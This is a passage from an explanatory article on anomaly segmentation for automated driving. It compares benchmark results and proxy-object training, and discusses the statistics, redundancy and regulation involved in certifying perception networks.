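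Later papers list lower region F1 scores for the same entry. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, give entropy training an F1 of 28.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 48.5% on RoadObstacle21, with the same average sIoU and region precision as in 2021. Several other methods' F1 scores are also lower, so the way F1 is averaged has probably changed. Comparisons with newer methods should use the later figures.

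### Use by other groups

Researchers outside the group have adopted the benchmark widely. *Segment Every Out-of-Distribution Object* (2024), by Zhao, Li and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas and Harvard, uses it to test a method that outputs masks of whole objects, and reports the method's region F1. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai (He and colleagues) uses both of the benchmark's datasets and its region scores. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports results on both datasets. *LARAD* (2026), on road anomaly detection, cites the benchmark and the entropy training paper, though a citation is weaker evidence of influence than a test.

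He and colleagues include entropy training as an older method for comparison, but build their own system on another method.

### Newer methods

Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025) compare 25 entries on RoadObstacle21 in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*. Entropy training ranks twelfth at the pixel level, and this table includes some of the entries ahead of it.

| Method | Uses proxy objects | Pixel score | Region F1 |
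|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy training | Yes | 85.1% | 48.5% |
| PixOOD | No | 88.9% | 50.8% |
| RbA | Yes | 95.1% | 57.4% |
| UNO | Yes | 93.2% | 77.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | Yes | 92.0% | 78.4% |

RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, a network that proposes whole regions and then assigns class probabilities to each. RbA, short for "rejected by all", flags pixels that fit none of the known classes. UNO adds a separate output for unknown objects. Working with regions produces fewer scattered fragments. However, the versions in the table use a component with about 200 million parameters, which Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk consider impractical for real-time use in a car.

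Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, including Gottschalk, presented the likelihood ratio method in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024). Segment Anything, a general-purpose network, first divides the picture into segments. The method then compares each segment with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles. A segment counts as an obstacle if its five nearest obstacle examples are on average at least as similar to it as its five nearest road examples. This rule needs no cut-off tuned on test labels and, like the maximum likelihood rule in MetaFusion, is designed to ignore how rare obstacles are.

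The method struggles with objects for which Segment Anything produces no segment. On the cleaned-up LostAndFound, it has by far the best region F1, 72.6% against 49.9% for entropy training. But to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it would have to flag every road pixel as well, probably because lowering the cut-off cannot recover an object that has no segment.

Vision-language models offer another way to find unknown objects. Gottschalk and colleagues align the features of a Mask2Former network with text descriptions of the known classes, and a pixel that matches none of the descriptions well gets a high anomaly score. On RoadAnomaly21 they report a pixel-level score of 95.1%, compared with 85.5% for entropy training, and a region-level score of 48.7%, compared with 28.7%. The pixel-level scores may not be directly comparable, because they had labels for only ten validation images from this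 dataset and do not make clear which images their score covers. They also fine-tuned the network using COCO objects as outliers, so their system still relies on proxies for unknown objects.

Some of the progress since 2020 is due to better underlying networks. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk repeated entropy training on DINOv2, a large network that learned general image features without labels. On the cleaned-up LostAndFound, the pixel score rose from 36.9% with plain entropy to 85.4%, slightly above the best entry in their comparison, and the region F1 rose from 30.4% to 58.8%. On RoadObstacle21, the pixel score rose from 42.7% to 81.5%, which is below the 2020 version's result. Retraining lowered the mean IoU on the known classes by about two points, which matters in a car because it meets known objects far more often than unknown ones.

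### Do the proxy images resemble real hazards?

COCO photographs show objects in kitchens, gardens and living rooms, and a network might learn to recognise those objects without getting better at noticing a lost exhaust pipe. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk themselves warn that networks may overfit to the proxy objects, and they ask whether an object still counts as unknown once the network has trained on similar ones.

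The choice of proxy matters. Before using COCO, Chan and colleagues tried the unlabelled objects in Cityscapes. The retrained network became better at spotting other unlabelled Cityscapes objects, but its score on LostAndFound fell from 0.46 to 0.17 because the entropy also rose on many ordinary pixels. They attribute the drop to a lack of variety in the unlabelled objects. Taking these objects from the same streets as the training data did not make up for that lack.

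With COCO, the gains carried over to objects from a separate dataset, which is good evidence against pure memorisation, although some of the test objects resemble things in COCO, such as animals. The evidence is weakest on Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are cut-outs pasted into Cityscapes images. Several newer methods paste COCO objects into street scenes during training, so they can score better on this dataset by detecting the same kind of editing. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* uses no proxies. It trails the proxy-based methods on Fishyscapes Static, but on real LostAndFound images it has higher average precision than all the proxy-based methods in its comparison.

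Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues argue that proxies need not match real hazards closely, because their method only requires an obstacle to look more like the stored obstacles than like free road. They also took their examples from a test vehicle's recordings of real obstacles, which are much closer to the task than COCO. The argument is convincing for a crate or a tyre but weaker for something flat and grey, such as a sheet of metal, which may well look more like road.

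Proxies still help when the same method is tested with and without them. On RoadObstacle21, they raise RbA's pixel-level score from 87.9% to 95.1% and its region F1 from 50.4% to 57.4%. But PixOOD beats the original entropy training without using any proxies. It is hard to tell from 31 kinds of obstacle how far either result extends to rarer hazards, and Chan, Lis and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety certificate. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk consider the existing datasets saturated and want new ones with moving and partly hidden objects, recorded with lidar and radar as well as cameras.

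## Mathematical rigour and the certification of perception systems

Suppose a network detects all 300 pedestrians in a set of test images. Its measured miss rate on those 300 is 0%. A statistical guarantee covers pedestrians the network has not yet seen, and it requires an assumption. If the 300 are a random sample of the pedestrians the car will meet, the true miss rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a network that missed 1% would detect all 300 only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). Certification is an authority's decision to allow a vehicle on the road. The authority also considers the brakes, the manufacturer's procedures and much else, and it can approve a car without any statistical guarantee for the network.

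### From an error to a safety argument

The group's argument for why its mathematics helps with safety is spread over several papers. Putting it into four steps is a reconstruction:

1. Define the error. In the 2018 work on meta classification, a predicted segment is false if it overlaps no real region of its class.
2. Estimate the probability of this error while the car is driving, without the true labels.
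3. Keep the monitor simple enough for a person to inspect. The first meta classifier was a logistic regression with one weight for each of a few dozen inputs, which Chan calls "hand-crafted metrics".
4. Use the result as evidence in a safety argument. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, consider indirect evidence reasonable if it rests on "assumptions that can be and are carefully checked".

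The third step has the least support in the members' own words. Chan's phrase is about how the inputs came about, not about inspectors. The group also moved on to gradient boosting and neural networks because they worked better, although they are harder to inspect. A formula that anyone can read may still give wrong probabilities.

Chan calls detecting unknown objects mandatory from the standpoint of functional safety, the engineering discipline that deals with malfunctioning electronics, because detection reveals whether networks are "operating out of their proper domain".

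### The price of a missed pedestrian

Defining the error sounds like the easy part, but some errors are much worse than others. Chan, Rottmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Ethical Dilemma when (not) Setting up Cost-based Decision Rules*, assign a cost to every confusion of one class with another. The computer then gives each pixel the class with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost of class j = c(j, 1) × p₁ + c(j, 2) × p₂ + … + c(j, K) × p_K

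Here c(j, k) is the cost of choosing class j when the true class is k, and it is 0 when j = k.

A pixel might have a probability of 0.99 of being road and 0.01 of being a person. If missing a person has a penalty of 1,000 and a false alarm has a penalty of 1, the expected penalty is 10 for choosing road and 0.99 for choosing person, so the pixel is labelled person. If both penalties are 1, it is labelled road. The usual rule of picking the most probable class is equivalent to giving every confusion the same penalty, so using it still involves a choice of penalties.

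Chan and colleagues tested three sets of costs with one network on the Cityscapes validation images. The "altruistic" costs prioritise road users and usually set the cost of missing a person at 1,000. The "egoistic" costs prioritise the car's passenger, and the "robotistic" costs are all equal. In the table, precision is the share of pixels labelled as person that show a person, and recall is the share of pixels showing a person that the network labels correctly.

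| Costs | Precision, road area | Recall, road area | Precision, pavement area | Recall, pavement area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 41.1% | 99.8% | 39.4% | 99.9% |
| Robotistic | 89.9% | 95.0% | 88.4% | 93.9% |
| Egoistic | 93.9% | 70.1% | 95.1% | 54.8% |

The network is the same in every row, so its rate of missed people is undefined until someone has chosen the costs. An authority that assessed the network without them would be assessing only part of the system. Chan and colleagues conclude that with any choice of rule, "in the long run human lives are weighted against other considerations". They call their own numbers ad hoc and do not recommend any of them.

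They do discuss how one might choose: by following a moral rule, weighing consequences or polling the public. A strict rule never to mistake a person for anything else would not work here. Softmax gives every class a probability above zero, so an infinite cost for missing a person would make the system label the whole picture as people.

The same difficulty affects the maximum likelihood rule, which Chan's thesis presents as a "mathematically natural" alternative to explicit costs. The rule divides each class's probability by how common the class is, which amounts to a larger penalty for missing rare classes. If road covers 30% of pixels and people cover 1%, the penalty for missing a person is 30 times that for missing road. That ratio depends on how much of the image each class fills and is unrelated to how bad it is to hit a person. The 2019 paper warns against settling the matter by picking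 a mathematically natural rule.

### How far a car would have to drive

In 2017 Germany's ethics commission on automated driving demanded that automated cars do less harm than human drivers. Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much test data it would take to prove this directly. In 2019, 4.0 people died per billion kilometres driven in Germany, or one per 250 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that a car's death rate per kilometre is below p, it must drive this far without a single death:

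N = −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p

Gottschalk and colleagues assume that the public will want automated cars to be at least ten times as safe as human drivers, and that perception may account for at most half of the remaining risk. Perception errors may then cause at most one death per 5 billion kilometres, and the test drive would have to cover 15 billion kilometres. With one labelled image every ten metres, that makes 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

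This is their most favourable case, and the least favourable needs about 15,000 times as many images. They acknowledge that several of the factors are guesses, but the conclusion holds even if those guesses are far off. For example, counting injuries instead of deaths cuts the requirement by a factor of about 127, but that is still some 12 billion images.

Engineers often handle such numbers with redundancy. If two separate systems detect pedestrians, the car misses one only when both fail. If their failures are independent, the two failure rates multiply, so each system's failure rate only has to be as low as the square root of p. This reduces the total test distance from 15 billion kilometres to about 520,000 kilometres, or 52 million images.

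If the failures are correlated, the multiplication no longer holds. For two systems that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 if the systems always fail together. Suppose each fails on one image in 1,000.

| Correlation | Both fail on one image in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 91,000 |
| 0.5 | 2,000 |

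At a correlation of 0.5, the second system merely halves the number of failures, and the true rate is 500 times what multiplication predicts.

Gottschalk and colleagues then measured the correlation for pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or tiny photographs. When both networks learned from the same images, it was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered it to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs, while using different network designs hardly changed it. Penalising shared mistakes during training pushed the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Five networks that each classified a digit from a different angle had a correlation of about 0.25 without any such penalty. Even the lowest correlation they found would reduce the test data needed by a factor of ten at most.

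The networks were most likely to share mistakes they made confidently. The correlation between their errors was close to 1 among the eighth of images with the lowest softmax entropy, and between 0.23 and 0.45 among the eighth with the highest. The most confident group probably contained few errors, so its figure is unreliable. If it holds for street scenes, though, a second network would tend to miss the same errors as an entropy-based monitor.

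Gottschalk and colleagues say that their results on letters and digits do not carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ physically. Such sensors may well fail more independently, but the manufacturer would have to prove it, and the group estimates that the proof would take about as much data as the original test. Measuring how often two systems fail together requires driving far enough to see joint failures, and redundancy was supposed to make that much driving unnecessary. This part of the argument does not depend on the toy experiments and is harder to answer.

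### The probability that the road is empty

Multiplying probabilities also gives wrong results within a single image, but here it overstates the danger. A car's planning software must determine whether the area ahead is free. If a segmentation network gives each of 1,000 pixels a 0.999 probability of being road, and the software multiplies these probabilities as if they were independent, it calculates only a 37% probability that the area is free. The real probability is much higher, because predictions for neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together.

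Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, estimate the probability for the whole area instead. They treat the centres of people and vehicles as points scattered by a Poisson process, a standard model in spatial statistics. Their network gives every pixel an intensity, and adding up the intensities over an area A, each multiplied by the pixel's size, gives the expected number of centres there, Λ(A). Then

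P(no centre in A) = e^(−Λ(A))

An expected number of 0.05, for instance, gives a 95% chance that the area contains no centre. The main part of the training loss is

loss = Λ(whole image) − sum of ln(intensity) at the true centres

The first term penalises high intensity everywhere, and the second rewards it where there are objects. Further terms fit each object's width, height and class, which statisticians call the point's marks. With these, the model can also estimate the probability that no object's bounding box reaches into the area.

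To test the estimates, Riedlinger and colleagues placed 50 random boxes in each of the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They grouped the boxes by predicted probability and compared each group's average with the share of boxes that were actually free. The average gap is the expected calibration error, shown here for boxes of 1,000 pixels.

| Network | Only road in the box, by multiplying pixels | No object centre in the box | No object overlapping the box |
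|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.2245 | 0.0029 | 0.0842 |
| HRNet | 0.1443 | 0.0019 | 0.1050 |
| SegFormer | 0.0593 | 0.0018 | 0.0737 |

The errors for object centres are tiny, but the test is easy. If an image of two million pixels contains 20 road users, a random box of 1,000 pixels contains a centre about 1% of the time, so a program that always predicted "99% free" would also have an error close to zero. The new model does better because it gives a wide range of probabilities, and most of them match the observed frequencies, with some deviation in the middle of the range.

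A car also needs to know whether any part of an object is inside the box, because it can hit the back of a lorry whose centre is well outside. The error for objects that overlap the box is roughly 30 to 55 times as large as the error for centres. Riedlinger and colleagues call these values "slightly worse", which understates the difference. On a dataset of drone pictures, the error reached 0.23 for the smallest boxes.

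"Free" here means free of people and vehicles, the only objects in the Cityscapes training labels. A road with a crate on it would still count as free, so the method cannot replace a detector of unknown objects. As an ordinary object detector, it is somewhat weaker than established ones, with a mean average precision of 49% to 55% against 57% and 59% for two well-known networks. However, it gives a probability for an event relevant to the planner, in a form that others can check. The group's argument needs such a probability, and ordinary detectors do not provide it.

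### Limits of the evidence

Developers fit all of these monitors to data, and a monitor can fail when conditions change, as meta classification did in bad weather. Retraining on about 100 local images can repair a meta classifier, but somebody must first notice the change and collect the images, which will not have happened on the first foggy morning in a new town.

A good average score is also weak evidence of how a method handles rare events. RoadObstacle21, one of the SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets, has 388 obstacles. Finding all of them would establish, with 95% confidence, that a method's miss rate is below 0.8%. But this holds only if the obstacles are a random sample of those that cars meet, and researchers picked them. Chan, Lis and colleagues write that the benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment". They explain that it applies only to the specified training regime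 and that the datasets are far too small to represent every kind of unknown object. Other researchers may also tune their methods to the benchmark.

Gottschalk and colleagues suggest a more modest use for uncertainty estimates, and cite the meta classification paper among the possible methods. The estimates could help testers pick out the recorded images where errors are likely. The researchers also suggest simulated streets, and strong "teacher" networks whose output stands in for human labels. This is a convincing way to find faults, but it does not by itself show how common they are, because testers who deliberately pick difficult images will find errors more often than they occur in ordinary driving. To estimate that, testers would have to correct for how they chose the images.

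Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, gives a guarantee under a stated assumption. A developer takes 999 labelled examples, scores how badly the network's output fits each true label, and notes the 900th smallest score. For a new example, the method returns every label that scores no higher. This set contains the true label at least 90% of the time, however poor the network is, provided that the new example comes from the same source as the 999. The 90% is an average over all images, so performance can be much worse on some kinds of image. If nine images in ten show daylight and the sets contain the true label for 95% of those, they can contain it for only 45% of the night images and still meet the guarantee.

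Formal verification proves, without sampling, that a network's output stays correct for every change to an image within a defined range. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, combines it with testing in a worked example about detecting stop signs. The chosen network kept the required score up to a haze level of 0.5. The haze was artificial, so a proof about it covers real fog only to the extent that the network responds similarly to both.

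### What standards and regulators ask for

Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, wrote the example to illustrate ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification from the International Organization for Standardization. The specification states that it is not possible to set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk, because uses of AI vary so much and the technology changes so fast. Manufacturers must instead build an assurance argument for each project, which can draw on both numerical targets and qualitative reasoning.

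In Hawkins's example, engineers start from the number of stop signs a car may miss per 1,000 miles and derive a requirement that the network detect a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. People who had no part in developing the network assemble the images for the final check. Errors can be correlated here too, because a branch may hide a sign in frame after frame. A network that finds signs in 95% of frames might therefore miss one sign in twenty entirely.

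The ISO specification also covers AI used as a safety mechanism. A carmaker that used a meta classifier to catch a segmentation network's errors would therefore need to argue that both models are safe.

Governments have taken a similar approach. In June 2026 the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must submit their safety procedures to audits, carry out credible tests, provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor their cars in service, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs.

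This allows the group's work to be used as evidence, but no authority has to accept it as proof. Gottschalk and colleagues complained in 2021 that new German legislation specified the sensing equipment of automated cars but set no minimum performance for the AI that interprets the sensor data. The UN regulation partly addresses this complaint by requiring evidence, but whether a system performs well enough still depends largely on the manufacturer's argument and the people who assess it.

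### Gottschalk and Rottmann in public

Gottschalk is publicly cautious about automated driving. In the MATH+ profile, he prefers the word "automated" to "autonomous" because the Greek idea of autonomy implies freedom and sovereignty, whereas the algorithms act automatically. He wants developers to widen the areas of use gradually and test critically. The gradual approach fits the mathematics, since a statistical guarantee holds only for conditions like those in the test, and a small area of use is easier to sample. He also warns that neural networks are vulnerable to misleading inputs, whether designed or naturally occurring, and sees vision-language models as a way to counter this.

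Rottmann is more guarded about foundation models, the large general-purpose networks that include many vision-language models. In the University of Wuppertal's German press release *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Bilderkennung verbessern* (2024), he says that they were trained on so much data that nobody knows where they stop working. He considers this a problem especially for systems that must be reliable, such as those that prevent accidents. The two views are compatible, because a network can fail less often and still fail in cases that nobody can predict. The definition of an unknown object is also harder to apply when no one can list what a network was trained on.

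A network may also misclassify a familiar object in an unexpected setting. In the later University of Wuppertal interview, Rottmann gives the example of a deer in the city centre. He also says that when robots share what they have learned, people must test the result again, because a robot may have learned something wrong and lost an ability it had before. A car likewise needs new tests when its manufacturer replaces its network with a newer one, because the old test results came from the old network.
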